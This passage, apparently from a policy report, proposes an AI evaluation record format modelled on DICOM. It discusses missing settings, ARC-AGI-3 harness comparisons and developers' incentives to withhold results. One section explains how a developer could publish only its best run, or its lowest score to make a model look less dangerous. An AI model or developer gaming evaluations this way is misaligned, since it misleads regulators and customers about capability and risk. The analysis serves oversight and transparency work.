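The website then flags missing settings, thin documentation, results from only one party and conflicting scores. It shows researchers which settings differ and gives policy staff a sentence in plain language. Reuel and colleagues wanted to make omissions visible without enforcing a standard, so the site gives no grades and sets no pass mark. A developer who leaves information out faces no penalty beyond readers' judgment.

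### How much information is missing?

All records in Every Eval Ever include the model's name. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, and 23% include the limit on answer length. The number of parameters and the license appear in 3%. The platform that ran the model appears in 27%, though the same model can give different answers through different providers.

That average gives a small format with careful records the same weight as a huge one with poor records. Batzner and colleagues also counted individual results and found the platform missing from 98% of them. Reuel and colleagues used the same kind of count and found the limit on answer length missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The two findings are not independent, because the second study draws on the first one's collection.

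Reuel and colleagues also report that the documentation of a typical test is 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of the 28 fields in their schema. The figure is low partly because the project had not finished collecting information. Only 211 of the 635 tests had one of the automatically compiled descriptions, so the typical test had none, even if its makers had explained it well in a paper. The field for whether a test is still maintained was empty for every test, and it can be filled only if someone volunteers the information to the project.

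The developer's own report was the only source for 15.1% of agentic tests, 12.5% of general tests and 0.8% of safety tests. Many safety tests in system cards use private questions or internal versions of a model, and a collection built from papers and leaderboards may omit them. The low safety figure therefore does not show that outsiders have checked developers' safety claims.

### AI products in medicine

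Makers of medical AI already have some documentation rules because their products have to work with hospital equipment. According to DICOM's guidance on AI, every company whose software produces DICOM files should publish a conformance statement, as scanner makers do. A program that outlines suspected tumors on a CT scan, for example, should save the result as a new image with its own identifier and label it as derived from another image. It generally may not overwrite the original scan, so a radiologist can still go back to it.

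The conformance statement does not cover how often the outlines are right or which patients' scans the developer used for training. A working group on AI is developing DICOM's support for these products, focusing on how they fit into clinical work.

*Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI* (Vreeman, 2025) describes a project by HL7, the main standards body for electronic health records, to add AI information to FHIR, its format for exchanging health data. The project covers labeling data that AI has influenced, recording the AI's inputs, recording how people and AI worked together, and documenting the model. If an AI wrote part of a patient's diagnosis, another hospital receiving the record could then see that. The project was still under way in November 2025.

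Vreeman, who leads HL7's standards work, admits that there was little enthusiasm for such records. Nearly everyone agreed that health data should include a history of where it came from, but organizations built their own internal systems because they had no strong business reason to share one. Vreeman expects AI to change this, since some academic medical centers now use more than 200 models. The forecast is plausible, though Vreeman's organization would write the standard.

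### Overlaps and gaps

| Format | Scope | Who controls it | Use by frontier developers | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system cards | A model or system, in prose | Each developer | Routine, with varying contents | No common fields |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Model, training and energy, but no test results | European Commission's code | Signatories commit to it | Numbers and boxes, but no schema |
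| NIST draft | Models and datasets, with test results optional | NIST, then international committees | Still a draft | No file format defined |
| SPDX AI fields | Models and datasets as software components | Linux Foundation project | None known to be routine | Structure and required fields |
| Inspect log | One test run in one harness | UK AI Security Institute | Unclear, since published results omit most settings | Structure of the log |
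| Every Eval Ever | Results from harnesses, papers and leaderboards | Volunteer maintainers | Mostly others submit their results | Required fields, data types and permitted values |
| Eval Factsheets | Design of a test | Researchers at Meta | Proposal only | Whether mandatory answers are present |
| Evaluation Cards | Models, tests and results combined | Research coalition | Others compile their results | Missing settings and conflicting scores |
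| STREAM | Reports of chemical and biological tests | Its authors | Outsiders have compared three developers' reports with it | Nothing, since people read the reports |

The formats overlap most in describing the model. A developer that used the EU form, NIST's template and SPDX would enter the name, release date, license, architecture and training data three times. The entries would not match exactly. For example, the EU form has a separate field for the number of parameters, while NIST's default profile lets a developer mention it in a general description. Harness logs and Every Eval Ever also record the same settings, but a converter copies them.

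No format reliably connects a model's documentation to its test results. The EU form includes evidence of the model's identity, such as a digital fingerprint of its files or the web address of the service. This could help a customer confirm which model someone tested, but downstream providers do not receive this field. Every Eval Ever relies on the names developers publish, some of which, such as "gemini-2.5-pro", do not include a date. If a developer changed the model behind an undated name, the results from before and after would appear to belong to the same model.

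Existing formats also handle confidential results poorly. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that details of an evaluation can help attackers as well as customers, which is especially true of tests for weapons knowledge. The EU form can give regulators more detail than it gives customers, but it contains no results. Every Eval Ever contains results and can note that a test's questions are private, but it has no way to give regulators a fuller version of the record.

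Existing formats cover the newer kinds of test least well. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format only partly supports tests that involve images and sound, people's preferences between answers, or groups of agents working together. System cards can describe all of these tests in prose, but prose lacks the advantages of a common format, and these tests are the hardest to compare.

Software can check whether some of these records are correctly formatted, but no AI format yet has an event like the Connectathon, where competing companies would have to open and use each other's records.

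## What would an AI evaluation record built on DICOM's design contain?

A DICOM file is a list of labeled data elements, one of which holds the image. Most of the rules for that list have little to do with medicine. They cover how to identify an object uniquely, which elements may be blank, and where a manufacturer may add its own elements. An AI evaluation record could follow the same rules and take most of its fields from Every Eval Ever. It could use JSON, a text format that DICOM supports and AI developers' software already reads, instead of DICOM's binary encoding.

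### Unique identifiers

The unique identifiers that DICOM gives to studies, series and images are strings of up to 64 digits and dots. According to the DICOM Standards Committee's *DICOM PS3.5 2024c* (2024), each identifier has a *root*, which identifies the organization that issued it, and a *suffix*, which that organization chooses and must never issue twice. Clunie shows the contents of a knee scan from 1989 whose identifier is 1.2.840.113619.2.1.2.1909421756.1.1.602501582. The first four numbers are the root of General Electric, which made the scanner. The company can number millions of images without asking anyone, because NEMA doesn't register individual identifiers.

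Software must not interpret the suffix. A program that sorted images by the date in one manufacturer's suffixes, for example, would fail as soon as the manufacturer changed its numbering.

An image needs a new identifier only when someone changes what it means. A hospital can replace the patient ID with its own number for the same patient without changing the image's identifier.

An AI record would need identifiers for the model version, the test version, the harness and the run. The developer would issue the model's identifier, and the test's maker would issue the test's. A leaderboard could then match models by identifier instead of counting "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as two models. Deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new identifier is harder. New weights clearly qualify. A new safety filter or set of standing instructions can also change the answers, but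 developers may change those often, so it might be easier to give filters and instructions their own identifiers.

Results can also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that five metrics were revised after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September. If each revised result had its own identifier, anyone who had quoted an earlier figure could find out which version it came from.

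### The data dictionary

DICOM's data dictionary gives every standard element a numeric tag, a name, a type of value and a meaning. Slice thickness, for example, has the tag (0018,0050). Clunie's knee scan contains only the number 5.000000 under that tag, and the reader gets the unit, millimeters, from the standard.

This works only if the software that wrote the file used the same definitions. The knee scan's file lists the strength of the scanner's magnet as 15000. DICOM specifies this value in tesla, and an ordinary hospital magnet is 1.5 tesla, or 15,000 gauss, so the number was presumably written in gauss, the older unit. A radiologist would spot the mistake immediately, but a program that sorted scans by magnet strength would not.

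An AI dictionary would have to settle similar details. A score of 0.703 in one record and 70.3 in another may be the same result. A limit on answer length should be in tokens, and its definition has to specify whether it includes the model's hidden reasoning. "Cost" could mean the price of one question or of the whole run, at list price or after a discount. Per-word and per-token perplexity would need separate entries.

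### From patient and image to model and answer

DICOM organizes images in a hierarchy. A patient has studies, a study contains one or more series, and a series contains images. The introduction to DICOM describes a study as roughly one ordered procedure and a series as roughly one step in acquiring the data, and notes that this is a simplification. The levels fit radiation therapy less well, but the standard requires them there too, so that existing software can handle the files with few changes.

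An evaluation record could use four similar levels:

| DICOM level | Counterpart in AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A model version | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Study | An evaluation that someone commissioned | A test on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 |
| Series | One run with fixed settings | The run with the standard harness |
| Image | One answer or attempt | One game |

Each DICOM file repeats the details of the levels above it. The DICOM Standards Committee's *Key Concepts* explains that a chest X-ray file contains the patient's ID, so nobody can separate the two by mistake. If each answer file repeated the model and settings, a researcher who downloaded a single failed game would know which model and settings produced it. The drawback is that errors also spread. Clunie warns of "garbage in, garbage out", because software that analyzes a mislabeled scan copies the wrong label into its results.

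The comparison between models and patients has limits. A patient remains the same person between scans, but an updated model may behave so differently that its old results no longer apply. The updated model should have its own entry, linked to its predecessor's. A test of several models working together has no single equivalent of the patient, so the record would have to list every model.

An AI record could also have a *comparison identifier*, modeled on DICOM's frame of reference, which marks the slices that software can stack into a volume. Runs would share a comparison identifier only if their conditions were similar enough for their scores to be ranked. The test's maker would publish the conditions for each identifier.

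### Required, empty and optional fields

DICOM sorts elements into three main types. A Type 1 element must be present and have a valid value, a Type 2 element must be present but may be empty, and a Type 3 element is optional. The group of elements describing an image's position includes all three. The distance between pixels is Type 1, because measuring distances on the image requires it. Slice thickness is Type 2, and one of the elements that can give a slice's location is Type 3.

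Some elements are required only in certain circumstances. For example, a file has to describe the contrast agent if the patient received one.

In an AI record, the model, test, metric and score would be Type 1. The temperature and the limit on answer length would be Type 2, and comments would be Type 3. If the model used tools, the record would have to list them, and if another model graded the answers, the record would have to name that model.

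Type 2 would probably improve on current practice the most. More than 90% of the results that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked a temperature, and most formats let a tester omit it without comment. *DICOM PS3.5 2026b* (DICOM Standards Committee, 2026) requires a Type 2 element to be present, and to be filled in if its value is known, but attaches no significance to the absence of a Type 3 element.

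DICOM permits an empty Type 2 element both when the device doesn't know the value and when there is a specific reason not to give it. A reader can't tell which applies. An AI record should add a short code for why a field is empty, such as "unknown", "withheld" or "not applicable". A developer reporting a test of weapons knowledge could then withhold the prompts without appearing to have forgotten them, and a regulator would know to ask for them.

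### Controlled vocabularies

For many descriptions, DICOM uses codes from published lists instead of free text. Each coded entry contains the code, the list it comes from, and its meaning in words. For a map of how freely water moves through tissue, the file can identify the quantity as (113041, DCM, "Apparent Diffusion Coefficient"). Other codes identify the unit (square millimeters per second) and the formula used in the calculation.

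The quantity and unit have separate codes because different quantities can share a unit. This matters even more in AI, where almost every result is a percentage. Accuracy, task completion rate and refusal rate can all be 70%, and only a code for the quantity would stop a program from comparing them.

People mistype codes, too. Clunie's slides give the code for "Measurement Method" as G-C036 in one place and G-C306 in another. The words beside the code make the slip easy to notice, but having software insert codes from a list would be safer.

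The original DICOM format for magnetic resonance (MR) images shows what happens without a fixed vocabulary. It had no standard element for an image's contrast type, which determines the tissues that look bright. Software had to guess the type from the scanner's timing settings or the operator's typed description. The knee scan's description, "COR T2", indicates T2 contrast, but its timing settings are more typical of proton density contrast, so two programs could reasonably label it differently. A newer MR format requires one of 12 terms for the contrast type, including "UNKNOWN".

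AI records could use similar lists for harness type, grading method, and whether the tester was the developer or an outsider. Those lists should also include "unknown", or people converting old results will pick whichever term seems closest.

### Private data elements

A manufacturer that invents a new scanning technique may have to record settings that the standard doesn't yet cover. It can put them in private data elements, which have odd group numbers, while standard elements have even ones. Two companies might choose the same odd number, so each must reserve a block of elements under its own name.

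In the committee's example, a company called Acme writes "Acme_CT_Parameters" in element (0029,0010), which reserves elements (0029,1000) to (0029,10FF). Element (0029,1001) contains the value 985. Any program can read that value, but only someone with Acme's documentation knows what it measures.

An AI format could do the same with a labeled section for each developer. Software that didn't recognize a label would skip that section and could still use the rest of the record.

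Larobina reports that some manufacturers put information in private elements even though public elements existed for it. Clunie writes that private elements for marking regions of an image are "evil & must be stopped".

Larobina also writes that DICOM sets no limits on private elements, which is slightly too harsh. The DICOM Standards Committee forbids manufacturers to use private elements in place of required ones or to change the meaning of standard ones. But manufacturers can still use private elements in place of optional ones, so the rule has the least effect in formats that require few elements.

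Information in private elements is also easy to lose. When hospitals remove patients' identities from scans for research, the basic procedure in the DICOM Standards Committee's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) deletes every private element, because the software can't determine which ones contain personal details. An option keeps those known to be safe. Larobina notes that some analysis programs work on the original scans but fail on the anonymized copies, possibly because they relied on the deleted values.

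The same could easily happen to AI records. A developer might put its memory settings in a private section, and a leaderboard might drop the sections it didn't recognize. Readers would then see two very different scores for one model with no explanation. A sensible rule would require any setting known to affect the score to also appear in a standard field. If no suitable field exists, the committee should add one once several developers need it.

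### The stricter MR format

The DICOM committee later tried requiring much more. By Clunie's count, the original MR format defined 44 attributes specific to MR images and made only two mandatory. The enhanced format defines 103 and makes 94 mandatory. The number of standard terms for filling them in rose from 38 to 228.

This was a great improvement for researchers, because their software could look up information it previously had to guess. But in 2017, Clunie described the enhanced formats for MR and two other kinds of scan as "produced by some vendors". Manufacturers that already sold working products probably saw little reason to rewrite their software, especially if customers' archives and viewers could not yet use the new files.

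DICOM's rules require changes to an existing format to be compatible with every earlier edition, so the committee could not make more fields in the old format mandatory and had to create a stricter format alongside it. The committee also needed a third format, "legacy converted", for old images that lacked the newly required information. So a choice about which fields to require can last for decades.

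An AI committee would face the same trade-off. If it required 94 fields at the outset, developers might ignore the format and almost no published results would qualify, but with only two required fields, a valid record could be nearly useless. The committee could start with a short required list, make most settings Type 2, and announce that a later version would require any setting most testers had begun to fill in. Older results could be labeled "converted" so that their gaps would not lower the standard for new ones.

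### An illustration: two records for GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses two kinds of harness. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

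Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness in November 2026. The illustrative records below use invented identifiers, and their entries for the question set and memory assume that ARC Prize used the same arrangements it had described for GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Field | Rule | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
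| Record identifier | Value required | 2.999.10.1 | 2.999.10.2 |
| Tester | Value required | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
| Model | Value required | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Fingerprint of model files | May be empty | Empty: unknown | Empty: unknown |
| Test | Value required | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Question set | Value required | Semi-private | Semi-private |
| Harness type | Value required | Standard | Provider adapter |
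| Memory between requests | Value required | Notes the model keeps | Hidden reasoning |
| Compaction | Value required | No | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | May be empty | Empty: unknown | Empty: unknown |
| Cost of run | May be empty | Empty: unknown | Empty: unknown |
| Metric | Value required | ARC-AGI-3 score, percent | ARC-AGI-3 score, percent |
| Comparison identifier | Value required | 2.999.20.1 | 2.999.20.2 |
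| Score | Value required | 70.3 | 100 |

Six fields differ: the record identifier, the harness type, the two memory settings, the comparison identifier and the score. A program building a leaderboard would first confirm that the test, question set and metric match. It would then find that the comparison identifiers differ, put the scores in separate lists and display the harness and memory fields as the reason. If a record had no comparison identifier, the program should leave it unranked.

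Someone who understands the test has to decide which differences between records make two runs incomparable, and the program can then apply that decision to thousands of records. Counting the fields that differ would not be a reliable substitute, because one changed memory setting can greatly change a score, while runs on different dates may still be comparable.

Mixing standard-harness and adapter results in one ranking would change which model comes first. On the standard harness, Faisal reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%. Ranking each model by its highest reported score would put Claude last, although it leads on the harness all three used.

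Even the two adapter scores may not be comparable, because each adapter uses features specific to one company's service. ARC Prize would have to decide whether the two scores could share a comparison identifier. Giving each adapter its own identifier would be safer, though readers might find so many separate lists annoying.

Faisal also reports that a team called Tufa Labs scored 72.56% in a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning programs can run offline. Software that checked only the test's name and the percentage would rank this score just above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score.

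The empty field for reasoning effort matters as well. In September, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results at several effort levels. The table shows four of them, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
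| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The headline comparison was 62.7% against 99.9%, a difference of about 37 points, but the first score came from maximum effort and the second from high effort. With both at high effort, the difference is about 45 points. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a program could subtract 70.3 from 100, but it should not attribute the whole difference to the harness without data showing that the effort was the same. Higher effort cost less because the model finished the games in fewer moves, so the program could not infer the cost from the effort either.

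Keeping the scores apart leaves open which harness is better. In July, before either Astra model came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and enabling compaction had tripled GPT-5.6's score. The company argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. A customer who plans to use those settings may reasonably care more about the adapter score, while someone comparing companies under common conditions needs the standard one.

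### A conformance statement for the issuer

The organization that issues such records would publish a conformance statement, as a scanner maker does. A short one for a tester in ARC Prize's position might look like this. The format doesn't exist, so all the commitments are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Format | Evaluation record, version 1.0 |
| Role | Creates records but does not import them |
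| Coverage | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private questions |
| Harnesses | Standard and provider adapter |
| Settings that may be empty | Reasoning effort, cost, fingerprint of model files |
| Individual games | Not supplied, to keep the questions from leaking |
| Private section | Number of moves per level, documented on the issuer's website |
| Corrections | New record and identifier, with a link from the old record |
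| Unfinished runs | Listed with the reason they stopped |

A company that runs a leaderboard would compare this statement with the one for its own software, much as a hospital engineer compares a scanner's statement with an archive's. If the company's software needed individual games to check the scores, the comparison would show that this issuer could not supply them. The company would also know to ask for the private section's documentation. As with DICOM, the issuer would write the statement itself, and someone else would have to test whether the records matched it.

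### Slice thickness and "dangerous capability"

The DICOM dictionary works well for slice thickness because everyone agrees on what a millimeter is. Engineers who scan a phantom may find that the nominal value is wrong, but they won't disagree about what it means.

"Dangerous capability" has no agreed physical meaning, and there is no phantom, or standard test object, for measuring it. One developer might use the term for a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a weapon, and another for a model that outscores experts on a written test. If both put "no" in a field with that name, software would treat the records as agreeing even though the developers meant different things. Even if a committee wrote a single definition, developers would still have to judge what counts as "substantial" help.

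DICOM structured reports can record measurements separately from judgments. A measurement has a number, a unit and, where needed, a method. A qualitative assessment is a coded question with its answer, and the report can refer to the images it is based on. An AI format could likewise keep scores in the run records and put the conclusion in a separate report. That report would list the runs used to reach the conclusion, who made the judgment and which threshold they applied. Software could then collect all the conclusions based on one threshold without mixing in the others.

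The fields in an AI evaluation record aren't always harder to define than DICOM's. DICOM's "study" fits only approximately outside ordinary imaging, and the type of contrast in an MR image is partly a matter of convention. Many AI fields, such as the date, the token limit and the number of attempts, are as easy to define as slice thickness. Definitions become difficult mostly when people want the record to include a conclusion about what the model can do.

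### What a valid record cannot establish

A record can follow every rule and still describe a test that doesn't measure what its makers claim. ARC Prize says its tests measure the remaining gap between current AI and a system that could learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. But the foundation evidently doesn't think a score of 100% would mean the gap has closed, because it is already developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal describes as a test of creating new ideas.

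ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test four abilities, including setting goals, since its games have no stated goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra has extreme difficulty working out what a user wants. This is one reviewer's judgment, and a puzzle's goal is different from a person's. Still, a buyer could easily take a perfect score as evidence of an ability that the model lacks in ordinary work. Adding fields to the record would not help buyers check for this ability; they would need other tests and experience with the model.

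The record also cannot prove that the tested model is the one customers use. A unique identifier shows only that the issuer claims two records concern the same model. An outside tester who reaches the model over the internet sees only a name and some answers, so the developer could be running a different version or different filters from those its customers get. A fingerprint of the model's files would help someone who could inspect the files on the developer's servers, but everyone else would have to trust that it matched.

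Missing runs are even harder to detect. Suppose a model averages 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. If a developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 64.6% on average (60 + 1.54 × 3, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution). The published record could be accurate in every field, including the settings, and still overstate the model's usual performance by nearly five points. A developer that wanted a model to look less dangerous could publish the lowest score instead.

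DICOM's service for reporting what a scanner has done suggests a way to make it harder to hide evaluation runs. The report includes when the examination began and ended, and it can list the images the archive should expect, so that the archive can detect any that never arrive. A test harness could register each run with an outside body before the first question, so that abandoned and unpublished runs would remain on the list. This would catch only the runs that a developer chose to register. To find an unregistered run on the developer's own computers, an auditor would need the company's internal logs.

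## Where do AI developers' commercial interests agree, and where do they conflict?

Nearly all AI developers would gain from a common format for evaluation records, though each would prefer one similar to the format it already uses. Their interests are less aligned on filling in the records, because an honest record can help a rival, deter a customer or become evidence in a lawsuit. A committee of developers could probably agree on the format on its own, but it would need outside pressure to get its members to disclose their results.

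### Choosing a format and disclosing results

Suppose developers A and B each have their own format. The payoffs in this table are invented to illustrate the choice, with A's first in each cell.

| Illustration: choosing a format | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each developer prefers its own format because then it doesn't have to rewrite its software. But B would rather use A's format (a payoff of 2) than keep its own, which A can't read (a payoff of 0). Once they agree on A's format, neither gains by abandoning it, so the committee has to help them choose a format but doesn't have to enforce the choice.

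The incentives for disclosure are different. Suppose both developers now use the same format and must decide whether to publish their full results, including the bad ones. The payoffs are again invented.

| Illustration: disclosing results | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developer A does better by withholding, whether or not developer B discloses. A gets 3 points instead of 2 if B discloses, and 1 instead of 0 if B withholds. B is in the same position, so both withhold and get 1 point each, although both would get 2 if they disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A committee can persuade both developers to promise disclosure, but each still gains a point by breaking the promise.

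Outside pressure can make disclosure a developer's better choice whatever the other does, if fines or lost sales from withholding lower its payoff by more than 1 point. Developers might also keep one another honest because they release new models repeatedly. If a developer caught withholding would permanently lose its rival's cooperation, then with these payoffs it should keep its word as long as it values the next release at least half as much as the current one. But this works only if the rival notices the withholding, and an unregistered test run is very hard to notice.

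Developers' interests also differ depending on their results. A developer with strong results has a reason to publish them, and customers may then suspect that developers who don't publish have weak ones. Marking a blank field as "withheld" would make the omission easier to see. But the suspicion does a developer little harm when most of its competitors leave the same field blank.

### Committees, markets and delay

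*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) uses a simple mathematical model to compare two ways firms can try to settle on a compatible format. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone makes an irreversible choice. In a market, one firm commits without discussion, and the others may or may not follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed.

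The payoffs in the format table can show why. We can model A and B as having two rounds to settle on a format, with each choosing at random between holding out and giving way. The odds are set so that neither could do better by changing its own. In the market, holding out means launching a product with your own format, and if both do it, they are stuck with two formats. In the committee, it means arguing for your format, and if both do it in the first round, they meet again. The market produces a common format in the first round 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the committee. By the end of the second round, the committee has produced one 70% of the time and the market 63%.

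In a third version of the model, firms can launch products while they negotiate. Farrell and Saloner found that this works better than a committee alone, presumably because the threat of a launch gives the other side a reason to settle. The ultrasound manufacturers' interim disk format put similar pressure on the DICOM committee, which added file formats to its draft partly in response. An AI committee therefore has little reason to discourage its members from releasing their own formats while it works.

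Negotiation can still take a long time when the members have a lot of money at stake. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, modeled how a committee reaches consensus and tested the model on the records of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. The IETF took longer and longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of participants who came from companies, and compared proposals that needed consensus with documents that didn't. Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would benefit, which grew as the internet rapidly became commercial.

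The evidence comes from one organization, and the IETF kept producing standards. But the AI industry is already far more commercial than the internet was in 1993, so a committee would face conflicts from the start that developed only gradually at the IETF. It could avoid some of them by leaving out the decisions with the most money at stake. Developers have little reason to fight over whether a field is called "token limit" or "maximum tokens", but they have a strong reason to fight over which test harness should be standard. The committee could provide a field for recording which harness was used and let each test's maker decide which results to rank together.

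### The Model Context Protocol

Developers have already agreed on one important format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a calendar, a database or a company's files. A program called a server lists what a tool can do and what information it needs. The AI application reads the list, sends a request in the required format and gets the result. Before MCP, each application generally needed its own connector for each tool, much as each viewing station had needed a converter for each scanner maker's format.

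Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. OpenAI, its closest rival, announced support the following March, and Google did so in April. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. This is close to Farrell and Saloner's combined version, because one company committed first and a shared organization then took over the negotiations.

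MCP made every participant's product more useful. A toolmaker that supports the protocol can reach the customers of several AI developers at once, and each developer gets access to tools it didn't have to build for. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, points out that many AI systems are built by several companies, including data suppliers, developers of the underlying model, and others that adapt or deploy it. These companies need standards that clarify who handles which function and how the parts connect.

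Anthropic also gave up little by sharing MCP, because it earns its money from models, not connectors. Picker was in much the same position when it opened its scanners to other companies' archives. Anthropic then handed MCP to a foundation, so rivals no longer had to worry that it might later change the protocol to suit itself.

Developers also had no reason to cheat on MCP, since an application that departs from the protocol may fail to connect and its customers will complain. MCP doesn't require developers to reveal how they trained their models or how often the models fail. An evaluation record has to include some of that information, and a false score in a correctly formatted record won't cause any software to fail. MCP is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on a record format, but hardly any evidence that they would fill in the records.

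### How much developers disclose

Developers' record on disclosure is poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their models and practices. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computation used in training, and how people use their models.

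Part of the drop reflects a stricter index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. But companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. Some also stopped publishing information they had released before. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

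IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little to gain from a high one. The disclosure table is consistent with this, although IBM's score shows that incentives differ between companies.

The type of customer may explain some of the difference. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the others for disclosures on data, computation and other inputs. Business customers may be more likely to ask where a model's data came from before they sign a contract, much as hospitals asked whether a scanner would work with their archive. Four companies are too few to be sure, and the index doesn't measure whether the disclosures are true.

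### Favorable settings and recorded failures

Each developer would like its rivals to report scores under common conditions while choosing the conditions that suit its own model. For example, the developers of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would each have reason to prefer the ARC-AGI-3 harness on which their own model scored higher. A format that records the harness lets readers see when a company has made a favorable choice, which that company may not want, although the record doesn't settle which harness is fairer.

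An inflated score is harder to detect when a model has seen the test questions in training. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A developer could report the percentage of test questions found in its training data without publishing the data. But this would give readers a reason to doubt its scores, and the developer would gain little if its competitors left that field of the record blank.

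Failures are riskier to record because the records can become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose a model fails a test for giving dangerous medical advice, the developer releases it anyway, and a user is later hurt. The user's lawyer could request the test record and use it to show that the company knew about the problem. Keeping no records is also risky, since the lawyer could argue that a careful company would have run the test. But a developer might reasonably prefer a vague paragraph to a field marked "failed", because the paragraph is harder to prove false.

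Disclosing details about training also carries a legal risk. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a list of data sources could help other copyright holders decide whom to sue. Since 2005, US law has let hospitals report errors to designated safety organizations with some assurance that the reports can't be used against them in court. A similar protection might make AI developers more candid, but it could also make it harder for someone harmed by a model to prove a case. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to create it, since a standards committee can't change the rules of evidence.

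### Trade secrets

Details about computation and training data are also trade secrets. If a rival learned how much computation went into one stage of training, it could copy the approach without paying for the failed experiments. Records of ordinary tests need few of these details, but some questions about risk can't be answered without them.

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw measures of training, the computation devoted to different areas, and the scores of unreleased models. METR also interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range roughly 1.3 to 3 times).

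METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check one of the main reasons for expecting the acceleration to continue.

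A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4. White called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that the refusal reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety.

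Anthropic's stated reason fits the disclosure table closely, because if only one company publishes such details, it helps its rivals and gets nothing back. The motive may not be purely commercial, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, and helping competitors move faster would work against that. Either motive would explain the redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

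### Results that could help attackers

Developers' interests mostly agree on tests of dangerous abilities, since none wants to publish instructions for making a weapon. The conflict is over who decides what is dangerous. A developer could label an embarrassing result a security risk, and an outsider who can't see the result couldn't challenge the label.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping information private, that malicious actors could use it and that it is commercially sensitive. A record format could give each reason its own code, such as "withheld for security" and "withheld for commercial reasons". A regulator might accept the security code for a set of weapons prompts but question it for the number of attempts. A dishonest developer could still choose the wrong code, but an evaluator with access to the result could say whether the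 code was right.

### Differences among developers

Developers of *open-weight* models let anyone download the model, so outsiders can rerun many of their tests. Developers of closed models provide access only through their own services. An open-weight developer could easily supply a fingerprint of the model's files and might want the format to require one. A closed developer would probably resist, since customers couldn't check anything with the fingerprint and it would change with every unannounced update.

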